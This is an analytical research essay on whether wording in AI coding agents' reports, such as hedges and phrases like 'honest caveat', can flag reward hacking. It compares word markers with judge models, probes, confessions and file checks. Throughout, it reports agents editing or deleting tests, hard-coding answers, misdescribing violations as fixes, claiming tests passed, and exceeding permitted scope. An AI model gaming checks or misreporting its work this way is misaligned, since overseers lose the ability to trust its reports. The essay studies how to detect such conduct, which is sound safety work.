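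Violations were harder to see in the final reports than in the reasoning. In one task, a test expected the wrong Fahrenheit value for 100°C. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 considered returning a trick number and wrote that this "feels like cheating". In its report, it called the wrong value a "calibration expectation" and wrote that all five tests passed. Qwen edited the test file in 18 runs, against its instructions, and described this as a repair: "Also fixed a bug in test_solution.py." Neither report's description of the violation contains a hedge, a booster or an honesty assertion.

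Only 30% of the reports explained the conflict clearly. Another 25% disclosed it partly, often in neutral terms like "calibration expectation" that few people would think to put on a word list in advance. Before the experiment, Ozer and Nti had registered a keyword search as their measure of disclosure. It identified 95 reports, whereas the judges found at least partial disclosure in 259, so the search found at most 37% of them.

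Excuses were much better predictors in another part of the study, where models chose between an honest option and a shortcut in written dilemmas. When Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine having human impulses, three sometimes chose the shortcut. Their answers contained an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse when they chose the shortcut and 0.02 when they chose the honest option. But every answer ended by stating the choice, so a reader could identify it without the excuses. An agent that leaves a violation out of its report has no need to justify it.

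Similar excuses did appear in the agents' reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, wrote that the tests "are the source of truth since I can't modify them". Ozer and Nti found these passages by searching the transcripts and did not measure how common they were in either cheating or honest runs. Researchers could reasonably add such phrases to the family of claims of legitimacy, as long as they test them on new runs.

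The dilemmas also give a reason to distrust a model's general statements about honesty. GPT-5.6 chose no shortcut in 200 dilemmas, and under the human-impulse prompt it gave moral reasons, such as honesty or harm to others, for 88 of its 100 refusals. But it cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

Agents may recognize their violations less often in other settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes agents that wrote a hack into their code but left it out of their reasoning or presented it there as legitimate. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a judge model rated 20,428 cases in which models broke public promises in games. Most models showed little awareness of deception in most of their lies, and how much awareness a model expressed was largely unrelated to how often it lied. Counting doubts or confessions in an agent's reasoning can't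 reveal a violation that the agent never discusses there.

### Kimi K3, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the three readings

Kimi and Gemini both cheated often, but they reported it so differently that the same honesty phrase could correlate positively with cheating in one model's transcripts and negatively in the other's.

Kimi disclosed the conflict at least partly in all 83 of its cheating runs. If honesty assertions introduce admissions, they should be common in those reports, but also in the reports from Kimi's 37 honest runs, where the agent had a failing test to explain. If they serve as cover, they should not increase in Kimi's cheating runs, because Kimi wasn't hiding the violation.

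Gemini concealed most of its violations in its reports, so the cover reading predicts many honesty assertions there, while the admission reading predicts few. But Gemini cheated in every run, so there are no honest runs under the same prompts for comparison. If its reports contained no honesty assertions, that could fit the admission reading, or it could just mean that Gemini rarely uses such phrases.

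To see how much these differences in disclosure matter, suppose that "honest caveat" appears in 40% of reports that disclose a problem and 10% of other reports, whether or not the agent cheated. The table shows the AUROC of a flag that treats the phrase as suspicious.

| Cheating agent's behaviour | Every honest run has a problem to report | One honest run in ten has a problem to report |
|---|---|---|
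| Discloses 84% of violations, as Kimi did clearly | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Discloses none | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The phrase is related to admissions in the same way throughout, yet the flag's score ranges from 0.35, clearly worse than guessing, to 0.61, about as good as the best human cues. Even the 0.61 would come mostly from violations the agent had already disclosed. The 0.35 is in the left column, which represents tests made up entirely of contradictory tasks. Such a test could make the phrase look like a sign of good conduct.

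Real honest runs can resemble the left column. The Claude models reported the conflict in 238 of their 240 runs, none of which contained cheating.

Looking for thoughts about getting caught doesn't identify concealment either. In 72% of its cheating runs, Kimi considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. That was the highest rate of any model, but Kimi never concealed its cheating. Gemini considered this in only 20% of its cheating runs, though its reasoning summaries may have left some cases out.

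A first test could use Kimi's transcripts, which include both cheating and honest runs. Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the auditor warning and in 26 of 60 with it, so 34 of its 37 honest runs came from prompts with the warning. An agent that expects a human reader may write more caveats for that reason alone, so a fair comparison would use only the runs with the warning, 26 cheating and 34 honest.

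Even a disclosure may contain none of the usual markers. In *Truthgate* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B attempted 36 coding tasks with a contradictory test and never hid a failure. In nine runs it edited that test and reported the edit, for example by writing that it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". That description discloses the change but misstates the reason for it. The experiment used one small model and simple tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often larger models conceal violations.

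### Hedges, deception and error

At least one study has counted hedges in deceptive and truthful answers from the same model. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two agents, both based on GPT-4.1. One agent had instructions that allowed it to deceive, and the other had instructions to tell the truth. Each visitor could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which was the deceiver.

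The deceptive agent used a hedge in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful one. Classifying a single answer by whether it contains a hedge gives an AUROC of 0.57. The deceptive agent also asked more questions back, 0.36 per answer compared with 0.12, and its answers were slightly shorter. Visitors identified it in 56.6% of 415 completed games. A statistical model using hedges, question marks, ellipses and answer length identified it in 75.6%.

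The 75.6% comes from an easier task than flagging an agent's violations. The model chose between two agents, exactly one of which was deceptive, and could combine several answers from each. A flag has to judge from a single report whether any violation occurred. Candussio and colleagues tested the model on new games, but these used the same three stories and the same language model as the games it was fitted to.

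The instructions also produced part of the difference. The deceptive agent had instructions to "divert" when the visitor asked about certain facts, which it could easily do by asking a question back, while the truthful agent had instructions to explain anything it left out. The agents in the palindrome task had no instructions to evade questions, and no one was questioning them in their final reports. The result shows that deception can increase hedging in a language model, whereas Hauch found that people hedge slightly less on average when they lie. It doesn't show that concealed reward hacking will increase hedging.

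Hedges are also weakly related to factual errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form. One question was which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete form referred only to "this chief". The researchers did not ask the models to express uncertainty. Human raters classified the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive.

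The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The three-level classification separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56. The models hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete and they had to guess what it was about, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is much weaker than the 0.75 that Pandey and colleagues found when they compared hedges with checking phrases in models' reasoning. The studies used different models and questions, so the gap doesn't prove that hedges are more informative in reasoning than in answers, but it is a reason not to assume that results from reasoning apply to final reports. The same caution applies to *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which found differences in word categories between reasoning that led to right classifications and reasoning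 that led to wrong ones.

Sadi and colleagues also had trouble deciding what counted as a hedge. The two raters' agreement on wording was moderate at first and became perfect after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. A fixed word list avoids such disagreement, but it can still make the same errors every time.

Some evidence suggests that detectors should rely more on what an answer claims than on how it sounds. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) split the background information given to a model into separate facts. A judge model then scored whether the answer omitted, distorted, avoided or obscured each fact, with hedging counted as obscuring. The scores detected deceptive answers in 600 written scenarios with an AUROC of 0.935. When each score was removed in turn, the losses were small, at most 0.027 for one judge model, probably because an answer that distorts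 a fact often omits or obscures something as well. Removing distortion had the largest effect. Unlike a word count, the method requires a list of the facts.

### Shortcuts in data analysis and real coding sessions

Prasad and colleagues examined what agents wrote during the team's prediction tasks, which contained planted shortcuts but usually also allowed an honest solution. Two judge models had labeled 681 runs as reward hacking, and another judge read the agents' comments on their methods.

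In 43% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In 17% it questioned whether the method was valid, and in another 33% it mentioned only general concerns such as overfitting. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 78% of its hacks and questioned it in 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented it as a success in 43% and questioned it in 35%. A flag based on expressions of doubt would therefore catch a far larger share of Sonnet's hacks than of DeepSeek's.

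Some of these differences depend on the prompt. Prasad and colleagues ran each task with and without a warning against invalid shortcuts. They found 238 matched pairs in which the agent hacked both times and the judge could classify its comments. The warning reduced the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success from 55.5% to 36.6%, and raised the share in which it called the shortcut invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%. An agent's wording can therefore change even when the judges classify its conduct the same way.

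The auditor warning had a similar effect on the coding agents that Ozer and Nti studied. It raised the share of cheating runs in which the model considered detection from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen, but neither model cheated noticeably less. These percentages include runs that only one of the two judges flagged as considering detection.

Neither study measured how common the wording was in honest runs, because both sets of judges read only violations. Prasad and colleagues did compare hacks with honest runs on one feature of the agents' work, the number of experiments an agent marked "keep" in its log. The runs they compared came from the same model and type of task, with equally large datasets and the same prompt. The count had an AUROC of 0.76, equivalent to a d of about 1.0. It describes conduct more than language, and the judges who labeled the runs could see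 the log, but the same kind of comparison would be a good way to test wording.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) has the best available figures for ordinary use. Zhang, at the research organization Transluce, used a judge model to search 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success or weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced "Integration Tests Converted". Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

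"Severe" means that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, so milder cases were presumably more common. A base rate of about 2% is therefore a reasonable assumption for serious violations in sessions like those in SWE-chat, although overselling doesn't always break a stated rule. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also found that agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done. Most of its 14 agent configurations never did so in 12 runs.

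Zhang's labels are unsuitable for testing markers. The judge read the whole transcript, and the definition of overselling includes overstating certainty. An agent that writes "definitely" could be labeled as overselling partly for using that booster, so boosters would predict overselling by definition. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. SWE-chat would still be a useful source of natural reports if researchers labeled violations from code and logs.

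### Designing a direct test

A direct test should compare how often the markers appear in violations and in honest runs from the same model and task. Researchers should register the word lists, matching rules and main comparison in advance. The natural choice for the main comparison is whether honesty assertions are more common in final reports from violations than from honest runs.

Registration matters because four marker families, two parts of the transcript and two outcomes (any violation, or only concealed ones) give 16 possible comparisons. If no marker predicted violations and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. In Ozer and Nti's registered analysis, pressure seemed to increase cheating (p = 0.046), but the result was no longer significant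 after they corrected for their four hypotheses (p = 0.093).

The second outcome is needed because the three readings of honesty assertions predict different patterns. The table compares the expected frequency of the phrases with the model's usual rate.

| Type of report | If the phrases are cover | If the phrases introduce admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals a violation | Higher | Usual or lower |
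| Discloses a violation | Usual | Higher |
| Honest run with a problem to report | Usual | Higher |
| Honest run with nothing to report | Usual | Usual or lower |

If the phrases are just a habit, they should appear at about the same rate in all four types of report. Kimi could provide many disclosed violations and Gemini many concealed ones, but the test also needs models that produce several types of report. Otherwise, a difference between types might only reflect a difference between models.

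Tasks other than coding could supply more examples of concealed failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or missing files. When an agent couldn't open the file it needed, the share of reports that didn't mention this ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Because the tool was broken, the agent can't have read the file, so researchers could label these runs without relying on the agent's wording. An unreported failure would count as a violation only if the instructions required the agent to report it.

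Researchers also have to decide whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as a violation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained detectors on 133,009 coding runs by Qwen3-8B and tested them on another 40,552. In tasks where the agent could edit the tests, several detectors trained to recognize only successful hacks did worse than guessing at recognizing all attempts, successful or not. The agent breaks the same rule whether or not the hack works, so a test of markers should normally count failed attempts as violations too.

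Jiang and colleagues used a comparison method that would suit markers well. They calculated a separate AUROC for each programming problem that had both hacks and honest runs, then averaged the results, which removed the effect of differences between problems. None of the test problems had appeared in the training data. One simple detector, which weighted each word by how distinctive it was, had an average AUROC of 0.95.

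That figure comes from running the word-count detector on the agent's final code and test files, not on a report to the user. A deleted test or a hard-coded answer changes the words in those files directly. The prompts also encouraged shortcuts, because the model rarely took them otherwise. The result is evidence that code reveals hacks, which was already likely, but it doesn't show whether reports do.

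For agents, each comparison should hold the model version, task and prompt constant. In an addition to their experiment, Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and asked them to explain any conflict. None of the 280 runs under this prompt contained cheating, and 279 reported the conflict. If researchers pooled these runs with the original ones, words that describe a conflict would seem to predict good conduct, even though the new instruction had caused both.

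Holding the task constant removes most differences in difficulty, but one attempt can still go worse than another. An agent that has failed four times may have more doubts to express and more reason to cheat. Researchers could compare runs with the same number of failed attempts before the violation, or before an equivalent point in honest runs. Also matching on the length of the final report could remove part of a real effect, because a cheating agent may have fewer problems to explain and so write less. The safest choice is to publish results with and without length matching.

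Researchers should then test the markers on models that weren't used to choose them. Ozer and colleagues ran 44 model versions from six families 60 times each, for a total of 2,640 runs. A similar study could set the word lists and thresholds using five families, test them on the sixth, and repeat this until each family had been left out once. It should leave out whole families because versions of the same model may behave similarly. A marker unrelated to violations would point in the same direction in all six families only about 3% of the time, assuming that families are independent and either direction is equally likely.

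Finally, the markers should predict violations better than simpler measures such as report length. In *RogueAI*, choosing the agent that wrote fewer words identified the deceiver in 60.8% of games, more often than the human players did. If report length alone predicts violations as well as a count of honesty assertions does, counting the assertions adds nothing.

### How pooling models can create a false signal

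The most important requirement is to compare runs within each model. Suppose models A and B each complete 1,000 runs. Model A uses the word "honest" in 60% of its runs and commits violations in 4%, while model B uses it in 10% and commits violations in 60%. Suppose also that the word has no relation to violations within either model. Pooling the runs would still show violations in 12% of runs with the word and 43% of runs without it, because model A uses the word more often and commits fewer violations.

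| | Violations in runs with "honest" | Violations in runs without "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 of 600 (4%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Model B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Both models | 84 of 700 (12%) | 556 of 1,300 (43%) |

Runs without the word are more likely to come from model B, which commits violations more often. In the pooled data, they are therefore more than three times as likely to be violations as runs with it, and a flag based on the word's absence would have an AUROC of 0.66, better than almost any single cue in the human literature. Within either model the AUROC would be 0.5, so the flag would be no better than chance for a user who worked with just one of them.

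Real data could easily look like this. The Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment never cheated, and Claude users are the ones who complain about the word "honest". If Gemini uses the word less, pooling their transcripts would make "honest" look like a sign of compliance. With a different selection of models, pooling could make it look like a sign of cheating and seem to confirm users' suspicions.

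Adjusting for each model's usual rate removes the difference in how often the models use the word, but not other differences, such as how their wording changes on difficult tasks. Researchers should therefore still compare violations with honest runs from the same model.

### How many runs a test needs

Violations are rare in ordinary use, which makes weak markers expensive to test. The precision of an estimated d depends mainly on the smaller group. If N is the total number of runs and p is the base rate, the standard error of a small d is about 1/√(Np(1 − p)). A test at the usual 5% significance level has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, when d is 2.8 times its standard error. This gives

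N = (2.8/d)² / (p(1 − p))

With a base rate of 2% and a d of 0.2, N is 196/0.0196, or 10,000 runs, of which 200 would be violations. Halving d quadruples the number of runs required.

| Base rate | Runs needed for d = 0.2 | Runs needed for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 20% | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 784 | 3,136 |

If a phrase appears in 10% of honest reports, a d of 0.2 would mean that it appears in about 16% of reports from violations. That difference would be hard to notice in everyday use.

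Contradictory tasks raise the base rate of violations, so the test needs fewer runs, but they also make the honest runs less typical. Researchers could also save work by keeping all 200 violations from 10,000 ordinary runs but coding only four honest runs per violation. The smallest difference they could reliably detect would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22. They would still have to produce and label all the runs to find the violations, so this saves effort mainly when people need to read the reports.

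These calculations assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at one task resemble each other. When a model always or never cheats on a task, cheating and non-cheating runs can't be compared within that task. Real tests may therefore need considerably more runs. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their analysis, which treated answers from the same game as independent.

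Existing data could still support a first attempt. Ozer and Nti have published their transcripts, and four of their models produced both violations (347) and honest runs (133). Comparing the two within each model could detect an effect of about d = 0.3 with 80% power, though also matching tasks could reduce that power. The SWE-chat sessions would allow about the same precision for severe overselling, because they include only about 86 cases (1.8% of 4,788 sessions). Researchers would first need independent labels for those sessions.

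A d of 0.3 is as large as the effects of the strongest single cues Levine lists from research on people. Either dataset could therefore reveal a strong marker, but a negative result would not rule out weaker effects, which are more likely. With 10,000 independent runs and a 2% base rate, an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.14 for d, or an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54.

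## What a flag would catch and how it compares with other checks

Even if a marker predicted violations as well as the better cues predict lying in people, a flag based on it would miss most violations, and nearly all the runs it flagged would be honest. For example, if 200 of 10,000 runs contained violations, close to the 2% rate that Zhang found for serious overselling in real coding sessions, a flag that marked 10% of honest runs would mark 980 of them.

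If the scores follow normal distributions, this threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the honest average. The average for violations is higher by d, so the share of violations above the threshold is

recall = Φ(d − 1.28)

With a d of 0.2, recall is Φ(−1.08), or 14%. The flag catches 28 of the 200 violations and also marks 980 of the 9,800 honest runs, so precision is 28/(28 + 980), or 2.8%. With a d of 0.55, the highest estimate for detail in human statements, recall is 23% and the flag catches 46 violations among 1,026 flagged runs, a precision of 4.5%.

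A judge model with a recall of 0.87 and a false-alarm rate of 0.047 would catch 174 violations and wrongly flag 461 honest runs, for a precision of 27% (174/635). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measured these two rates on another dataset, which consists of short programming solutions. A judge reading long agent transcripts could do much worse.

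| Method | Violations caught, of 200 | Runs flagged | Precision | Transcripts to read per violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of 1,000 runs | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 50 |
| Marker with d = 0.2 | 28 | 1,008 | 2.8% | 36 |
| Marker with d = 0.55 | 46 | 1,026 | 4.5% | 22 |
| Judge model | 174 | 635 | 27% | 3.6 |

At ten minutes per transcript, a reviewer would need six hours to find one violation with the weaker marker and a little over half an hour with the judge.

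Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the flag with a d of 0.2 marked only 1% of honest runs, it would flag 101 runs in total, and about three of them would be violations. To catch half of the violations, it would have to flag about 4,200 runs. It would need a d of about 2.8 to match the judge, which is three times what Hartwig and Bond calculated for all the human cues in a typical study combined.

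Counting a rare phrase directly gives a similar result. If "honest caveat" appeared in 10% of honest reports and 16% of reports from violations, the difference would again be a d of about 0.2. Searching for the phrase would flag 1,012 runs, of which 32 would be violations.

### The same flag at different base rates

A flag's precision would depend heavily on how often a model cheats. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat in its own tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

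The table applies the same three checks to four of these rates, assuming that recall and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Model and cheating rate | Precision, d = 0.2 | Precision, d = 0.55 | Precision, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% | 11% | 17% | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6% | 24% | 35% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

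On Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs, the flag would have a precision of 70%, compared with 62.8% for choosing runs at random, and it would miss 86% of the violations. A fairer measure is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of a violation, which equals its recall divided by its false-alarm rate and doesn't depend on the base rate. That factor is 1.4 for the weaker marker, 2.3 for the stronger one and about 18.5 for the judge.

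The real figures would differ, because a marker's error rates depend on each model's style. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to test for cheating, so the cheating rates in them don't show how often these models cheat in ordinary work.

A model's base rate also isn't fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256, where they could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The weaker marker would have a precision of 52% in the first group and 2.8% in the second, so an estimate from one group would be badly wrong for the other.

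### Judge models

Judges look much less reliable on TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding transcripts from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, which average 26 messages, and software engineers checked them. Just over half contain a reward hack. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

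These scores average two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for honest runs, so they don't measure the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number. On TRACE, random guessing would score about 50%, while a judge that never flagged an honest run but caught only one hack in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 made this kind of error as a judge, raising no false alarms but catching only a small share of the hacks.

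Every judge model did better when it could compare transcripts, and Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points when it saw ten together. Judges also identified the type of hack more accurately when more of the transcripts in a group were honest, which is encouraging because most runs in ordinary use are honest. They were good at recognizing edited tests but much worse at recognizing hacks, such as misusing a tool, that require the judge to understand the purpose of the task. Newer judges may do better, since the study tested models available in January 2026.

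Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 transcripts per judge to see why some judgments were wrong. Judges often called a run harmless because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. They made the same mistake when the agent was open about a flaw, such as inefficient code, as if admitting the flaw made it acceptable. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but it suggests that an "honest caveat" could make a judge more lenient, even when it concerns something trivial and the agent has hidden a violation elsewhere.

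The judge in the worked example had instructions not to trust the agent's explanations, which may have helped. Its task was also fairly easy, because every hack replaced the function that ran the tests. Wong and colleagues found that another judge, Qwen3 235B, caught only 14% of reward hacks in medical conversations where the model agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. In the example of 10,000 runs, even this judge would catch 28 violations among 342 flagged runs. The weaker marker catches the same number but flags three times as many runs.

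### Checks of code and files

A program can often detect a violation without interpreting language. Jiang and colleagues found that in tasks where agents could edit the tests, they did so in 98.2% of the runs where they took a shortcut. Comparing the test file before and after the run would therefore catch nearly all of these violations. This check would catch none in tasks where the agent cannot edit the tests, and it would raise false alarms where agents have good reasons to edit them.

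Other checks cover different violations. *RewardHackingAgents*, a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen (2026), relies on records of the agent's actions, as BenchShield does. It tracks code changes and which files the agent opens to detect tampering with the scoring program and use of held-out data. Hidden tests can expose hard-coded answers, but Jiang and colleagues found 150 runs in which a program with a shortcut also passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs combined special cases for the visible examples with a method that solved the hidden ones. On EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to what a judge caught.

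The main limitation of checking logs is that someone has to know what to look for. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. A log would record the deletion, but only someone who knew the other team was using the file could tell that deleting it was wrong. Counting cue words would be even less useful, because an omission has no words to count.

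### Asking for a confession

A user can also ask for an admission in every run instead of looking for one in the final report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it had to follow, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

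In one example, the model was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the counts were wrong, and then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. It is informative when a confession leaves out an instruction, but the absence of "honest caveat" from an ordinary report could mean that nothing went wrong, that the agent concealed something or that it used a different phrase.

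Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all runs, so it doesn't show what share of violations the method misses. That would be 8.8% if half of the runs contained a violation, and 44% if a tenth did. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and attributes most of the missed violations to confusion about the instructions or unnoticed mistakes.

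Asking an ordinary model whether it cheated is less reliable. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope. When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge these actions, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described the action accurately but said it was allowed. So it's better to ask an agent what it did than whether it cheated, and then to check its answer against the log.

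### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while generating text, so it doesn't depend on whether the model uses a particular phrase. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the output. However, it used only one benchmark, and Jiang and colleagues point out that its labels recorded whether the response came from a model trained to hack, not what the response did. A probe could therefore learn to recognize the model instead of the behaviour.

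Jiang and colleagues labeled individual runs instead. They combined several probes with features of the final code and test files, and separated shortcuts from other runs on the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.997. Monitoring added only eight milliseconds. But they trained the detector on 26,329 shortcuts by the model it monitored. Most of these shortcuts came from runs with prompts such as one telling the agent to succeed "by any means necessary". On new runs without such prompts, the AUROC was still between 0.96 and 1.00.

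Probes do worse when their training examples don't match the violations. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on examples of the same hack it had to detect, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. Another, trained on deceptive responses from unrelated datasets, reached 0.84 on the same programming tasks. At the chosen threshold, this second probe caught 51% of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. In the example of 10,000 runs, it would flag 1,043 runs, of which 102 would be violations, a precision of 9.8%. That is still much better than either word-based flag.

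The matched probe had a precision of 92% on a sample in which, by the reported figures, more than a third of the responses were hacks. If 2% of responses were hacks, its precision would be about a quarter.

The main practical obstacle to using probes is getting access to a model's activations. A company can read those of its own models, and anyone can read those of an open-weight model, but users of commercial models receive only text.

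### Where a word count could still help

A word count takes almost no computation and works on any transcript, so even a weak one could be useful, for example for choosing which transcripts to read first. When NIST, the US standards agency, searched agents' transcripts for cheating, people confirmed every successful case its review tool found, but the agency warned that the tool could have missed others. A reviewer with time for 1,000 transcripts and no access to a judge would find about 28 violations with the weaker marker, compared with 20 by reading at random.

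To justify this use, the marker would have to find more violations in new runs from the same model than random selection or sorting by report length would. One trial might not be enough to show this, because in the example a useless marker would find 28 or more violations by chance about 4% of the time. Reviewers should also keep reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, because otherwise they cannot learn what the marker misses.

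The marker is a poor way to choose which transcripts a judge reads. Sending the judge only the 1,008 flagged runs would save about 90% of the cost, but the judge would catch about 24 violations instead of 174, assuming its errors are unrelated to the marker.

Another use is to combine the marker with a judge's score. If the two are independent and normally distributed within violations and within honest runs, the best combination has an effect size of

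d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

The judge in the example has a d of about 2.8, so adding a marker with a d of 0.2 would catch less than one additional violation at the same false-alarm rate. Adding a marker with a d of 0.55 would catch about two additional violations. The gain is larger when the judge is poor. If the judge had the error rates from the medical conversations, adding the stronger marker would raise the number of violations caught from 28 to 37.

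Even these estimates of the gain are optimistic, because a judge that reads the report has already seen the marker. A marker would be worth adding if the judge and marker together caught more violations in new runs than the judge alone, at the same false-alarm rate. It could also help by showing when the judge is likely to be wrong. If researchers found that a judge missed more violations when the report contained "honest caveat", they could have it assess those runs again without the agent's messages.

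Word counts are better suited to comparing model versions, because averages over many runs can reveal differences too small to help judge a single run. Suppose the share of reports containing "honest caveat" rises from 10% to 16% between versions. With 1,000 reports from each version on the same tasks, the difference would be four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

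Such a change could come from a new writing style unrelated to cheating. To treat it as a warning of more violations, researchers would need to show that the phrase's frequency and the verified violation rate rose and fell together across many earlier versions. The 44 model versions that Ozer and colleagues tested would be a good place to check this.

But even if the phrase is unrelated to cheating, a change in its frequency changes how many honest runs the flag marks. If a new model version writes "honest caveat" in half of its honest reports, a flag that used to mark 10% of honest runs will mark 50%. Anyone who uses the flag should therefore check the phrase's frequency after every update.

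### The cost of errors

Whether a flag is worth using depends on how the effort of reading a transcript compares with the value of finding a violation. With the weaker marker, a reviewer reads 36 flagged transcripts per violation found, compared with 52 unflagged ones. The flag therefore changes which transcripts are worth reading only if finding a violation is worth between 36 and 52 readings. Below that range none are worth reading, and above it all of them are. The range is 22 to 58 for the stronger marker and about 4 to 360 for the judge.

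A reviewer with limited time can still use a weak marker to decide which transcripts to read first. But automatically rejecting flagged work would discard 980 honest runs with either word-based flag, and 461 with the judge.

A flag based on honesty assertions could also penalize agents for admitting what they did. Suppose, as before, that "honest caveat" appears in 40% of reports that disclose a problem and 10% of other reports. Suppose also that agents disclose half of the 200 violations, and that one honest run in ten has a problem to report. The flag would then mark the following runs:

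| Type of run | Number of runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed violation | 100 | 10 |
| Disclosed violation | 100 | 40 |
| Honest run with a problem to report | 980 | 392 |
| Honest run with nothing to report | 8,820 | 882 |

Only 10 of the 1,324 flagged runs would be concealed violations, while 432 would contain an open admission of some problem. An agent that cheated would have a 40% chance of being flagged if it admitted cheating, but only a 10% chance if it didn't. A company that used the flag to choose between models could therefore favor the one that conceals more.

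OpenAI tried to avoid this problem when it designed confessions. Boaz Barak and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can report itself and still keep the reward for its original answer. Reviewers of flagged transcripts can apply the same principle by recording whether the agent disclosed the problem, without treating the disclosure itself as an offence.

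## Whether the markers survive training

A marker that works on one model version may fail on the next. The model's vocabulary may drift for reasons unrelated to cheating, training may reward reports for sounding honest, or a company may penalize flagged runs during training. Drift mostly changes how often a phrase appears, while penalizing flagged runs can make the phrase more common in runs without violations than in runs with them.

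### How fast favourite phrases change

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models. It counted a reasonably common word or phrase as a tell if a model used it at least twice as often as people did. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Druck works for Graphite, which sells search-marketing services, but the company has released the articles and the tells, so others can check the counts.

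The 45% makes turnover look a little faster than it is, because it is a share of both models' tells combined. If the two lists are about equally long, 62% of each model's tells also appear on the other's list. Some of the remaining tells may have changed very little, since a phrase drops off the list if its rate falls from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate. Even so, a list built for Sol would lose more than a third of its entries at the next release.

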